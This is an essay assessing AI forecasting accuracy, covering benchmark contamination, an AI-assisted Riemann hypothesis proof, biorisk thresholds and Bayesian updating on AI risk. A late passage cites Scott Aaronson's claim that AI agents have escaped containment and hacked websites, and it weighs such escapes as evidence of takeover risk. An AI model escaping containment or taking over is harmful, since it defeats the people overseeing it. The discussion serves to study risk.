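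If a model solved every sound problem and none of the faulty ones, it would score about 84%. The best score at the end of 2025 was 80.9%. To reach the respondents' forecast of 88%, a model would have had to pass at least 22 of the problems that the engineers judged faulty. Epoch AI's author had found the shortfall puzzling and doubted that errors in the benchmark caused it, because earlier analyses had found errors in 5% to 10% of problems. OpenAI's audit makes errors a much more likely explanation. The respondents may have correctly forecast how well models would write code by then but overestimated how much of that ability the test could measure.

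Some models pass faulty problems, and the audit suggests that they may have been trained on the solutions, since the projects are public. This is known as contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible, worth about six points of its score. In one of them, the hidden tests required an option called "edit_only" that the description didn't mention, and GPT-5.2's written reasoning included that option, recalled from the software's release notes. OpenAI also used another model to probe GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for memorised material. All three reproduced the original repair or specific wording from the problem for at least some tasks.

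OpenAI recommended a harder replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, but soon retracted that advice as well. Scores on its 731 public problems had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, a gain of 2.6 in log-odds. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, about 30% of the problems are broken. An automated review confirmed by a researcher found 200 bad problems, and a separate review by engineers found 249. Most of the faults make the problems unfairly hard, but some tests are lax enough to pass an incomplete fix. The best score is higher than the share of sound problems, so models must be passing some of the broken ones.

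Flaws like these can make an accurate forecaster look wrong in either direction. Contamination and lax tests raise scores, so a forecaster who was right about ability will appear to have underestimated progress. Overly strict tests lower scores near the ceiling, so the forecaster will appear too optimistic. A benchmark may also change while a forecast is open. OSWorld's makers altered most of its tasks in July 2025, and about a tenth of the tasks depend on live websites, so the scores of 24.5% at the start of the AI Digest's survey and 72.6% at the end don't come from quite the same test.

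Faulty problems can't explain the jump in FrontierMath scores, because errors in the answer key would lower scores. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reported that all existing models together had solved 57% of the problems at least once. Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems, cautiously assumed the true figure was 10%, and judged another 20% to be out of reach for models of the time. The later score of 94% means that newer models solved most of the problems judged out of reach, so the combined results of existing models over many attempts did not show the limit of what their successors could solve.

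Contamination is also an unlikely explanation for the results at the Mathematical Olympiad, which sets new problems every year. A flawed test set therefore probably doesn't explain the gap between the superforecasters' low forecast for the gold medal and the result. In 2025 the AI systems that reached gold-medal level all failed the sixth problem, usually the hardest. *Hurtling through 2026* records, in a mid-year check of predictions, that several systems got a perfect score in July 2026.

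As agents improve, time horizons become hardest to measure precisely at the level of ability that forecasters most want to know about. METR has few tasks long enough to challenge the newest agents, and it has had to estimate how long a person would need for some of these tasks. The range for Claude Opus 4.6 was 5 to 66 hours, so in February the model could have seemed compatible with both Cotra's original forecast of 24 hours for the end of the year and a much higher one.

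Abilities that can't be scored automatically may also be improving at a different pace. The perfect Olympiad score fulfilled one of the more modest predictions that *Hurtling through 2026* checked. A more ambitious prediction, which had not come true by the middle of 2026, was that an AI given a one-paragraph request would write an original text adventure with at least ten hours of play, as good as an admired game in the genre.

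## Milestones that came early and promises that came late

A computer can check every step of a mathematical proof written in a language such as Lean. In November 2026, such a check confirmed a result that few people had expected so soon.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859, implies that the prime numbers are spread as evenly as they could be, or nearly so. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for a solution, as it did for each of the other six Millennium Prize Problems. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with one of the company's unreleased Claude models. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that the proof came as about 17 million lines of Lean code with no readable paper. The next day the communities that maintain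 Lean and its mathematical library confirmed that the code proves the hypothesis. By Alpöge's account, he guided the work to the right setting, and Claude far outpaced him near the end.

Only days earlier, the central estimate on Metaculus for when the Riemann hypothesis would be solved had been 2035. A month before that, Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had suggested 2050, according to *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026). *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a similarly poor forecast, in which Claude gave the result a 0.05% chance within a 40-day window and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated.

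The Metaculus figure makes the miss look larger than it was. Mowshowitz points out that many users don't revise their forecasts regularly, so the crowd's estimate includes old opinions. In July it had still been in the 2040s. If half the users had last looked at the question in July and guessed 2045, and the other half had looked in November and guessed 2030, the combined figure would fall between the two, later than anyone who was paying attention expected. Mowshowitz thinks the real expectation in November was somewhat earlier than 2035, but nowhere near 2026.

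A central estimate also hides the spread around it. On a related question, Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024), the median was December 2035, but the 17 forecasters together gave a 26.5% chance of a solution before 2030. People who think something has a one-in-four chance of happening by 2030 can't be very shocked when it happens in 2026. (The question requires an AI working independently and a paper in a peer-reviewed journal, so Alpöge's guided proof doesn't settle it.)

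There had also been public hints. In August Anthropic described a new result that Claude had found during a failed attempt to prove the hypothesis. On 6 October OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results, including one on a weaker version of the hypothesis. Alpöge's timeline starts with one of OpenAI's announcements from that day and ends with the finished proof on 16 November. So for the last few days before the announcement, Metaculus users were forecasting something that had already happened.

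Todd says AI solved its first Millennium problem in September 2026. In December 2024, AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 people who had published at leading AI conferences. According to Todd, their median date for AI solving a long-standing mathematical problem of this kind was about 2054. That forecast was off by about 28 years, and because it was less than two years old, its age doesn't explain the error.

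VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* reports that the previous AI Impacts survey, from 2023, put the same achievement 27 years away, around 2050. The expected date therefore moved back by about four years while models were improving quickly at mathematics. The 2023 respondents also expected AI to be able to physically wire a new house in 17 years, ten years sooner than they expected it to solve a Millennium problem, but AI achieved the mathematics first.

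People who followed AI more closely did better, though not well. The median expert on the panel run by Murphy and colleagues gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. Todd gave 7% by the end of 2027. He had expected a wide gap between hard problems whose answers somebody already knows, like those in FrontierMath, and problems that need a new idea. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people who did foresee such progress, in July 2025. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, called his forecast "pure fantasy".

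### A threshold in virology

A milestone in biology that came early bears more directly on the risk of catastrophe. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters about the danger from language models. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%. That estimate rose to 1.5% if models had gained certain abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a written test about troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

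In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median respondent expected models to match a team of virologists on a test only after 2030. When the researchers then gave the test to virologists, they found that OpenAI's o3 had already reached that level. Some of the error may have come from misjudging the virologists rather than AI, because respondents had to guess how well a human team would do as well as how fast models would improve.

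Taken literally, the experts' answers imply that the yearly risk was already about five times what they had thought. But a written test is a proxy for what people can do in a laboratory, and the laboratory results were less dramatic. In 2025 the organisation Active Site ran a randomised trial in which novices attempted the kind of laboratory work needed to make a virus. Those with access to language models were not significantly more likely to complete the whole sequence of tasks than those with only the internet. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 after seeing the results. Superforecasters had predicted the trial's results more accurately than specialists in biosecurity or virology.

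OpenAI rates its models' ability to help people make biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. Respondents to the AI Digest's survey for 2025 gave a 30% chance that the company would raise this rating from "medium" to "high" that year, and it did. Epoch AI found that many respondents had correctly doubted that models would invent new kinds of threat, but had not expected models to give much help to people with only basic training. However, the rating is a company's judgement of its own product, so this outcome is weaker evidence than a test score.

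### Revenue

Forecasters have also underestimated how much customers would pay for AI. The figures below are annualised revenue, usually the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve.

| Forecast | Predicted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AI Digest respondents, for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| *AI 2027* scenario, for OpenAI in 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
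| Superforecasters, for OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| *AI 2027* scenario, for the largest AI company in September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |

The survey partly caused the first of these misses by giving respondents a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By the end of that year the companies were earning about $6.4 billion. Many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, but even tripling the correct figure gives $19.2 billion, far below the outcome. Epoch AI calculates that revenue grew 4.8-fold.

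Revenue may not keep exceeding everyone's forecasts. Todd's median forecast for the leading companies' revenue at the end of 2026 was $225 billion, and he thinks this may be his only forecast that proves too optimistic.

### Radiologists and drivers

The best-known late promise is a prediction by Geoffrey Hinton, who later shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks. In 2016 he told an audience in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it obvious that AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, hospitals are still hiring radiologists, and US training programmes offered a record number of places in 2025.

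Hinton's prediction was much closer to right about image analysis than about radiologists' jobs. As early as 2017, Stanford researchers reported a system that was better at spotting pneumonia on chest X-rays than the average of a small group of radiologists. But radiologists also advise other doctors, carry out procedures and deal with unusual scans, and somebody has to take legal responsibility for the diagnosis. Hinton has since said he spoke too broadly and had only image analysis in mind.

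Self-driving cars have also arrived later than promised. In October 2016 Elon Musk said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. In April 2019 he predicted more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Neither happened. Waymo, Google's sister company, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and has since expanded to other cities. The technology therefore works in places that a company has prepared for, but it has not replaced drivers in general.

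More recently, the heads of AI companies have made dated promises. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Six months later that was not true of the software industry as a whole. Todd estimates that reading "six months" from such leaders as six to eighteen months would have worked quite well since early 2025. By that standard these promises were months late, a much smaller error than the median researcher's forecast for mathematics, which was off by decades.

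### Programmers who expected to save time

The programmers in a randomised trial that METR published in July 2025 were also too optimistic about AI, though unlike executives they had nothing to sell. Sixteen experienced developers did 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and a random draw decided for each task whether they could use AI. They expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, but they took 19% longer with it. Afterwards, they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. The economists and machine-learning experts METR consulted had predicted a cut of nearly 40%.

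METR's later work suggests that AI had begun to help. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, cites a METR study in which developers worked between 1.04 and 1.2 times as fast with AI as without it. METR thought this estimate was probably too low, because people who expected to benefit from AI were less likely to join a study that sometimes took it away. The developers of 2025 had expected to work about 1.3 times as fast, which was still above the measured range.

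In April 2026 Anthropic's staff estimated their own speed-up at about fourfold on average. The update suggests that this is an overestimate, and the trial is a good reason to agree, since its participants couldn't tell whether they had lost or gained time even after doing the work. One of the update's authors puts the speed-up at AI companies at about twofold.

### The AI 2027 scenario

*AI 2027* is a useful check because it made dozens of specific predictions in April 2025, which its authors have since graded. In February 2026 the AI Futures Project found that quantitative measures were advancing at about 65% of the scenario's pace, so a year of progress in the scenario took about a year and a half in reality. It later revised the figure to about 75%.

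The overall figure combines very different results. Revenue ran slightly ahead of the prediction, while OpenAI's valuation fell behind. The top score on SWE-bench Verified was 74.5% in mid-2025, well short of the predicted 85%, although the benchmark's faults may explain part of the gap. The authors also lowered their estimate of how much AI was speeding up research when the scenario began, which put this measure behind schedule from the start.

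The 65% figure also depends on the method of averaging. It came from grouping the predictions into categories before averaging. Averaging the individual predictions gave 75%, and their median was 84%. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gave a range of 70% to 90%, but it had dropped some old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores. Part of the apparent acceleration since February may exist only because the list of predictions changed.

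Some of the scenario's political and social predictions have been less accurate than its technical ones. It predicted that China would merge its AI projects into one national effort by the middle of 2026, which has not visibly happened. Its largest quantitative error was in predicting how prominent AI would become in the public's mind.

*AI 2027* described the course of events its writers found most likely, but their median forecasts were later, so a pace of 75% doesn't mean that AI fell short of their expectations. Eli Lifland, a co-author, had a median of 2030 for an AI that outperforms the best human programmers, a milestone the scenario placed in 2027.

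### Effects on the economy

AI has not yet had large effects on GDP or employment. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69% of the firms used AI, nine in ten executives said it had made no difference to employment or productivity at their firm over the past three years. The executives used it for an average of an hour and a half a week. They expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years.

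This can be reconciled with the boom in revenue. A hundred billion dollars a year is a lot for two young companies, but it is less than a thousandth of the world's output. Firms may also pay for AI before it makes them more productive. And the executives answered at the start of 2026, when the largest AI companies were earning about a third of what they earned by July.

According to Todd, most forecasters expected AI to have no large economic effects by now, and they were right, so the lack of such effects should not count as a failed forecast. Only the boldest predictions of disruption are behind schedule.

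### Impressive and useful

A popular reading of this record is that models become more impressive as fast as optimists about AI progress predict, but more useful only as fast as sceptics predict. The interviewer Dwarkesh Patel wrote this in a remark that Epoch AI quotes.

There are good reasons to expect such a pattern. Developers can use reinforcement learning to train a model over millions of attempts at any task a computer can mark. Mistakes on such tasks also do little harm. If a model produces one valid proof in a thousand attempts, Lean rejects the other 999 and the theorem is still proved. A car that made one dangerous mistake every thousand miles would be unfit for the road, since Americans drive roughly 80 million miles for each traffic death. Outside mathematics, people often have to check the work by hand, which can take as long as doing it.

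Radiology and the virology results both fit this account. In virology, models matched experts on a written test well before they made much difference to novices in a laboratory. METR's trial fits too, because the developers were working on large projects with standards that no automatic test fully captured.

But the pattern has several exceptions. Revenue depends on people finding AI useful, or at least expecting to, yet it came early. Everyday use did too: Todd reports that most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%. Conversely, scores on SWE-bench Verified were below forecast, even though a computer marks the test.

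The comparison is also uneven because the forecasts that proved too slow were mostly the medians of surveys and panels, whereas the promises that came late were bold predictions volunteered by individuals such as Hinton, Musk and Amodei. A panel asked in 2016 to forecast the employment of radiologists might well have come close. METR's trial is the best evidence that AI tools can also be less useful than ordinary forecasters expect, since its participants and experts made their forecasts beforehand. However, it covered only 16 developers, using the tools of early 2025.

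### Which surprises people remember

People are more likely to remember surprises that came early than those that came late, because a breakthrough is announced and makes headlines on a particular day, while one that fails to arrive has no date for newspapers to report. Psychologists have long known that people judge how common something is partly by how easily examples come to mind.

Uneven memory can badly distort the record. Suppose forecasters predict when 100 milestones will arrive, and 10 come surprisingly early, 10 surprisingly late and 80 about when expected. If people remember half of the early arrivals, a tenth of the late ones and a twentieth of the rest, they will recall five early arrivals, one late one and four that came about when expected. Early surprises will then make up half of the cases they remember, though they were only a tenth of the total. Some late arrivals become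 famous, as Hinton's did, but usually because a famous person made a memorable promise.

People can also choose the milestone after the fact. Mathematics has hundreds of well-known open problems, and whichever ones AI solves first will look like remarkable achievements, even if those problems just happened to suit its methods. The Riemann hypothesis is much less open to this objection. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI whom Mowshowitz quotes, says people had named it in advance as a warning sign of dangerously capable AI more often than any other problem.

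Timing creates a subtler bias, which would remain even if everyone had a perfect memory. Among long-range forecasts, the errors visible in 2026 are almost bound to be underestimates of AI progress. A forecast that something will happen in 2054 can prove too slow at any moment, but nobody can show that it was too fast until 2054 has passed. We can already see which of the 39 tasks in the 2023 AI Impacts survey AI has done ahead of schedule. If AI can't wire a house until 2060, the researchers who said 17 years were too optimistic, but no one will know for certain until the 2040s.

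The remedy for these biases is to fix a list of questions in advance, all with the same deadline, and then grade every one. The AI Digest's survey for 2025 had eleven questions. One lapsed when OpenAI stopped rating its models' powers of persuasion. On four of the other ten (two benchmarks, the weapons rating and revenue), events moved clearly faster than respondents expected. Four came out roughly as expected. The two that moved more slowly were SWE-bench Verified and the share of Americans who would name technology as the country's most important problem, which respondents put at 2% but was about 0.6%.

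That record leans towards underestimating progress, but much less than a collection of famous surprises would suggest. Its respondents already expected rapid progress, so more typical forecasters have probably underestimated it by more. Todd, who was more optimistic than most of the expert panel, graded five of his formal forecasts and found that three outcomes fell within his stated range, while in the other two cases he had predicted much slower progress than occurred.

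Fixed lists also leave things out, because somebody chooses what goes on them. About half of the AI Digest's questions were about benchmarks related to AI research, where companies were working hardest to improve, and none were about radiologists, driverless cars or GDP.

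## What a run of surprises should do to a forecast

Suppose a forecaster accepts that people who follow AI have underestimated it more often than overestimated it. She could respond by widening her ranges or by moving her central guess. These two corrections can change a risk estimate by very different amounts, sometimes in opposite directions.

### Wider ranges or a different centre

A forecaster's past errors can show whether she should shift her central guesses or widen her ranges. She first divides each error by the standard deviation of that forecast, which measures how far off she expected to be. (In a bell-shaped forecast, about two-thirds of the probability lies within one standard deviation of the centre.) Suppose four outcomes differed from her central guesses by +2, −1.5, +1.5 and −2 standard deviations. The errors average zero, so she doesn't need to shift her central guesses,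 but a typical error was about 1.8 times as large as she expected, so she should make her ranges about 1.8 times as wide.

Now suppose the four errors were +1.3, +1.4, +1.6 and +1.7. They average 1.5 and hardly vary, so the problem is her central guess. Wide enough ranges would cover these outcomes too, but her central guess would still be too low, and she would waste probability on very low outcomes.

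How a forecaster should respond to a run of surprises can depend on which forecasts she counts. In the XPT, AI results beat the forecasts while climate technology fell short of them. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, but the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. A participant who looked at her record on all new technologies would see errors in both directions and widen her ranges, whereas one who looked only at AI would shift her central estimate. The AI record is more relevant to an AI forecast, but it contains fewer questions.

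It also helps to find out why the errors happened. Todd says he had corrected his two mistakes, misreading percentage points and hedging between trends, by the end of 2025, and his forecasts were more accurate afterwards. He predicted a six-hour time horizon at 80% success for the end of 2026. That was about twice what most people expected, and in October it looked on track.

Forecasts don't need correcting for errors that the forecasters have already learned from. By 2026 superforecasters were no longer always more cautious about AI than experts, so adjusting their new forecasts to make up for their errors in 2022 would correct for those errors twice.

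### Weighing four surprises

The XPT's four AI outcomes can show how strongly a run of surprises supports one view over another. A likelihood ratio is the probability one view gave to an outcome, divided by the probability another view gave to it. Experts gave the MATH result 21.4% and superforecasters gave it 9.3%, so the likelihood ratio is 2.3 in favour of the experts' view of AI progress. The ratios for MMLU, QuALITY and the Olympiad are 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7.

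If the four questions were independent, the factors would multiply to about 65. Someone who began with even odds between the two views would then assign the experts' view a probability of 98.5%.

Treating the four results as independent implies that superforecasters gave them a joint probability of about one in 32,000, and experts about one in 500. Participants probably didn't think the combination was that unlikely, because someone who learned that a model had done unexpectedly well on MATH would surely have raised their forecast for MMLU.

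At the other extreme, a single cause, such as general improvement in language models, might have decided all four results. They would then count as one piece of evidence, which would multiply the odds by a factor of about 2 to 4, depending on which of the four questions is used to represent it. For example, if any advance big enough to win the gold medal was certain to produce the three benchmark scores too, the probability of all four results equals the probability of the medal. The factor is then 3.7, and a probability of 50% rises to 79%.

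The right answer is between these extremes because the results shared some causes but not all. Larger models and more training data helped on all three benchmarks. The gold medal came in 2025, after developers had started to train reasoning models, and a forecaster who knew the benchmark scores could still have failed to foresee that change. Counting the benchmarks as one piece of evidence and the medal as another gives a factor between 8 and 13. That is probably still too high, because developers built the reasoning models on top of ordinary language models.

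A likelihood ratio also compares only how well two views did against each other. Suppose a third forecaster had given each of the four outcomes a 50% chance. If the outcomes were independent, her probability for all four would be one in 16, which is 31 times the experts' probability. The experts' view could therefore do much better than the superforecasters' and still be much too cautious.

Even the largest factor would have a limited effect on an estimate of extinction risk. The superforecasters' median for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38%, and the AI experts' was 3%. Giving the two figures equal weight produces an estimate of 1.7%. Weighting the experts by a factor of 3 raises this to 2.3%, a factor of 10 to 2.8%, and a factor of 65 to almost 3%. Shifting weight toward the experts can't raise the estimate above their own 3%, however strong the evidence.

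Even this assumes that people who forecast AI progress well also judge extinction risk well. The Forecasting Research Institute found no sign of that among the tournament's participants, as the correlations between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-term risks were all close to zero. But the accuracy scores covered 38 questions, many about energy or weapons, so they could have missed a link specific to AI.

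### How far to move the centre

A forecaster shouldn't correct for the whole of her average error, because some of it was luck. Suppose that she had no idea beforehand whether her forecasts were biased towards fast or slow progress, and expected any bias to be about as large as the random error in a single forecast. If n independent forecasts were too slow by an average of 1.5 standard deviations, her best estimate of the bias is:

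bias = 1.5 × n/(n + 1)

With five forecasts, this gives 1.25 standard deviations. But if one cause drove all five errors, the forecasts count as one, and the estimate falls to 0.75. For an arrival date with a standard deviation of ten years, she would then move her central guess by 7.5 years instead of 12.5.

The AI Digest's survey for 2025 provides a real test of how much correction would have helped. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* singles out the hacking benchmark Cybench as the one clear miss, 20 points too low. That error is about 1.0 in log-odds. If respondents had guarded against such errors by adding 1.0 to all their benchmark forecasts, they would have done this:

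| Benchmark | Actual forecast | Forecast with 1.0 added in log-odds | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 62% | 82% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 60% | 80% | 72.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 95% | 80.9% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 64% | 40.7% |

The full correction would have increased the average error from 10.1 points to 11.5, while half of it would have reduced the error to 8.4. A modest correction can therefore help where a large one does harm. Four benchmarks are too few to establish the right correction, though, and nobody could have calculated the half-size one in advance.

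### What a wider range does to a risk estimate

Suppose a forecaster uses a normal distribution, or bell-shaped curve, for the year in which a dangerous ability will arrive. She thinks safeguards will be ready in 2035, so she wants to know the chance that the ability arrives before then. The curve extends into the past, but she knows the ability has not arrived yet, so the last column removes the years before 2027 and rescales the rest of the curve.

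| Median and standard deviation | Before 2035 | After 2065 | Before 2035, if it has not arrived by 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2050, 10 years | 6.7% | 6.7% | 5.7% |
| 2050, 20 years | 22.7% | 22.7% | 11.6% |
| 2040, 10 years | 30.9% | 0.6% | 23.4% |
| 2030, 5 years | 84% | Almost 0% | 78% |
| 2030, 10 years | 69% | Almost 0% | 50% |

Doubling the standard deviation of a forecast centered on 2050 more than triples the chance of arrival before 2035. It raises the chance of arrival after 2065 by the same amount, so a forecaster who widens her range to be cautious must also give more weight to very slow progress. Moving the median to 2040 raises the chance of early arrival further and makes very late arrival much less likely.

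If the median is 2030, the same doubling of the forecast's width lowers the chance of arrival before 2035 from 84% to 69%. Widening a forecast raises the chance of arrival before any date earlier than the median and lowers it for any later date. Moving the median earlier raises the chance of arrival before every date.

Removing the years that have already passed reduces the effect of widening the forecast. With the median at 2050, widening then roughly doubles the chance of arrival before 2035 instead of tripling it, because much of the extra probability had gone to years before 2027. Moving the median earlier keeps most of its effect. The simple figures, which still include the past years, therefore overstate how much uncertainty adds to risk.

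The shape of the curve matters too. A forecaster might think that the ability will probably take decades but that one new training method could bring it within five years. She should then add a small second peak at the early date, which raises the chance of early arrival without making very late arrival more likely. Hypermind's software didn't allow forecasts with two peaks.

### Changes of mind that a forecaster can foresee

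If surprises keep making a person more worried, she may wonder why she doesn't simply adopt the higher estimate now. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007) states the principle behind this thought. For any hypothesis H and possible evidence E:

P(H) = P(H|E) × P(E) + P(H|not E) × P(not E)

The left side is today's probability, and the right side is the average of the two probabilities she might hold after looking, weighted by how likely she is to see each result. If seeing E would raise her estimate, not seeing E must lower it. LessWrong's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* gives the standard name for this, the law of total expectation.

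Yudkowsky illustrates the mistake with the witch trials that Friedrich Spee, a priest, described in 1631. The judges took a wicked life as proof of guilt and a good life as proof that the accused was pretending. Someone makes the same mistake if they treat an unexpected leap in AI as a sign of danger because nobody can predict the technology, and then treat steady progress as a sign of danger because nothing can stop it.

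Suppose a forecaster's risk estimate is 10%, she thinks there is a 5% chance of a startling AI result next month, and such a result would raise her estimate to 12%. A month without one must then lower it to about 9.9%. She could easily notice the rise of two points and overlook a fall of a tenth of a point. But she expects about nineteen months without a startling result for each month with one, and nineteen of these small reductions add up to about two points. If she leaves them out, her estimate will climb over the years without good reason.

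A quiet period often justifies only a small reduction in a risk estimate. *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* illustrates this with two theories about Russia's president. Under one, each new type of weapon that the West gives Ukraine carries a 2% chance that he will use a tactical nuclear weapon. Under the other, the chance is zero. Someone who starts with even odds and then sees three such deliveries pass without a nuclear strike should still give the dangerous theory a 48.5% probability. Similarly, a few model releases without a disaster should only slightly lower the risk estimate of someone who thought each had a small chance of causing one.

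Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist formerly at OpenAI, asks for the same consistency from people who used to dismiss the danger. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), he recalls that twenty years ago many of his colleagues expected clear warning signs before any AI takeover, such as AI agents escaping from containment and hacking websites, or solving Millennium problems. They said they would panic then. He thinks both signs have now appeared, and objects to people who respond by naming a new sign to wait for.

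If the absence of these signs was a reason for calm, their arrival has to be a reason for concern. How much concern depends on how likely the signs were to appear even if AI stays under control. Suppose they were certain to appear before a takeover. If they had only a 20% chance of appearing without one, seeing them multiplies the odds of a takeover by five. If they had an 80% chance, the factor is only 1.25. Mathematical results seem likely in either case, because people want AI to prove theorems. Escapes from containment are better evidence, because developers try to prevent them.

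The principle is often mistaken for a stronger one, that people should never be able to predict which way they will change their minds. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith corrects this in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023). He imagines somebody who thinks there is an 80% chance that a future model will be "scary smart". If it is, she will put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 50%, and if it isn't, at 10%. Her estimate today should be:

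0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%

She can predict that her estimate will probably rise from 42% to 50%. There is a smaller chance that it will fall by much more, so the expected change is zero.

Carlsmith thinks many people break this rule because distant events don't feel real. Today, such a person might put the chance of catastrophe at 20% if the scary model arrives, and so give 18% overall. When the model arrives and she can use it, she finds she believes 50%. If she could have foreseen that reaction, and she trusts it, her overall estimate should have been 42% from the start.

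He found the same problem in his own work. In 2021 he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that people would build sufficiently advanced AI systems by then at 65%. Together these implied that if such systems existed, he would put the chance of catastrophe at only about 8%. He realised that he expected to be far more frightened than that, and soon more than doubled his 5% estimate.

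The principle also limits how likely a person can think it is that she will become much more worried. If her estimate is p and she gives a probability q to its rising to x times p, that possibility alone contributes q × x × p to her average future estimate. The average can't exceed p, so q can't exceed 1/x. If her estimate is 1%, she should think it at most 50% likely that it will ever reach 2%, and at most 10% likely that it will ever reach 10%.

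The limit is severe for very low estimates. Carlsmith applies it to the philosopher David Thorstad, who had put the risk at one in five million. Anyone with that estimate should think there is at most a one-in-10,000 chance of ever seeing evidence that raises it to 0.2%. The XPT's figures are less extreme, and someone who held the superforecasters' median of 0.38% should have thought there was at most a 13% chance of ever agreeing with the experts' 3%.

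People who are almost certain of disaster face the same limit in the other direction. Someone who puts the probability of disaster at 99.99% should see less than a 1% chance that their estimate will ever fall to 99%. Carlsmith recalls overhearing somebody say that he would accept empirical arguments for concern but only theoretical arguments for comfort. That person had ruled out being reassured by experience, so he had no grounds for being alarmed by it either.

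Some people who think disaster is unlikely can still reasonably expect to become a little more worried. Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, suggested an example to Carlsmith. A boat passenger is 80% sure there is a waterfall ahead. If there is, it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill her, so her risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, she will see a sign a mile ahead. She is 80% sure she won't see one, and if she doesn't, her estimate will rise to 10%. The missing sign would not explain a jump to 50%. Someone who expects very advanced AI but thinks it will probably be safe is in a similar position, and should become slightly more worried with each year that passes without a slowdown.

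These limits apply to what a person should expect beforehand. If she now thinks her old estimate was careless, they don't require her to stay near it, and Carlsmith would rather she admit the mistake and change it. He also accepts that reactions to seeing something up close can mislead. For example, a person with a phobia of flying knows that she will overestimate the chance of a crash once she is on the plane, so she shouldn't adopt that estimate in advance.

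If a run of AI surprises leads a forecaster to believe that next year's models will again exceed her central guess, that guess is too low and she should raise it now. Once she has, another year of rapid progress is no longer a surprise, and on its own it gives her little reason to raise her risk estimate again.

### When the argument behind an estimate may be wrong

Surprises can also weaken confidence in the reasoning behind a forecast. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out what this means for very small risks. When a scientific report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, that is the chance if its argument is sound. The full probability is:

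P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

Here X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument has a serious flaw and, if it does, a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe. The second term is then one in a million, a thousand times the report's own figure, so almost all the risk comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

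A one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all papers were scrutinized as closely as the leading ones, and papers can contain serious errors without being retracted. One safety analysis of a particle collider at Brookhaven, in New York State, put the yearly chance of creating a dangerous form of matter below two in a billion. The argument had about 30 steps. Even a one-in-10,000 chance of a mistake at each step adds up to a 0.3% chance of a flaw, far more than the risk the analysis calculated. The collider had been running for five years before two researchers noticed an oversight in the safety case. The Earth's survival was weaker evidence of safety than it seemed, because nobody would have been there to observe the result if a collision had destroyed the planet.

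*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) cites an even smaller figure from the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, who spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider would cause a black-hole disaster. No human argument is reliable enough to justify that much confidence by itself.

The formula has a much weaker effect on most estimates of AI risk, because they aren't tiny. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes this point in reply to the worry that people could use minute probabilities of disaster to forbid almost anything. In the calculation below, a run of bad forecasts persuades somebody that there is a 20% chance her argument about AI is flawed. If it is, she would fall back on 3%, the XPT experts' median for extinction by 2100.

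| Estimate if her argument is sound | Estimate allowing for a flaw |
|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0.6% |
| 0.12% | 0.7% |
| 3% | 3% |
| 20% | 16.6% |

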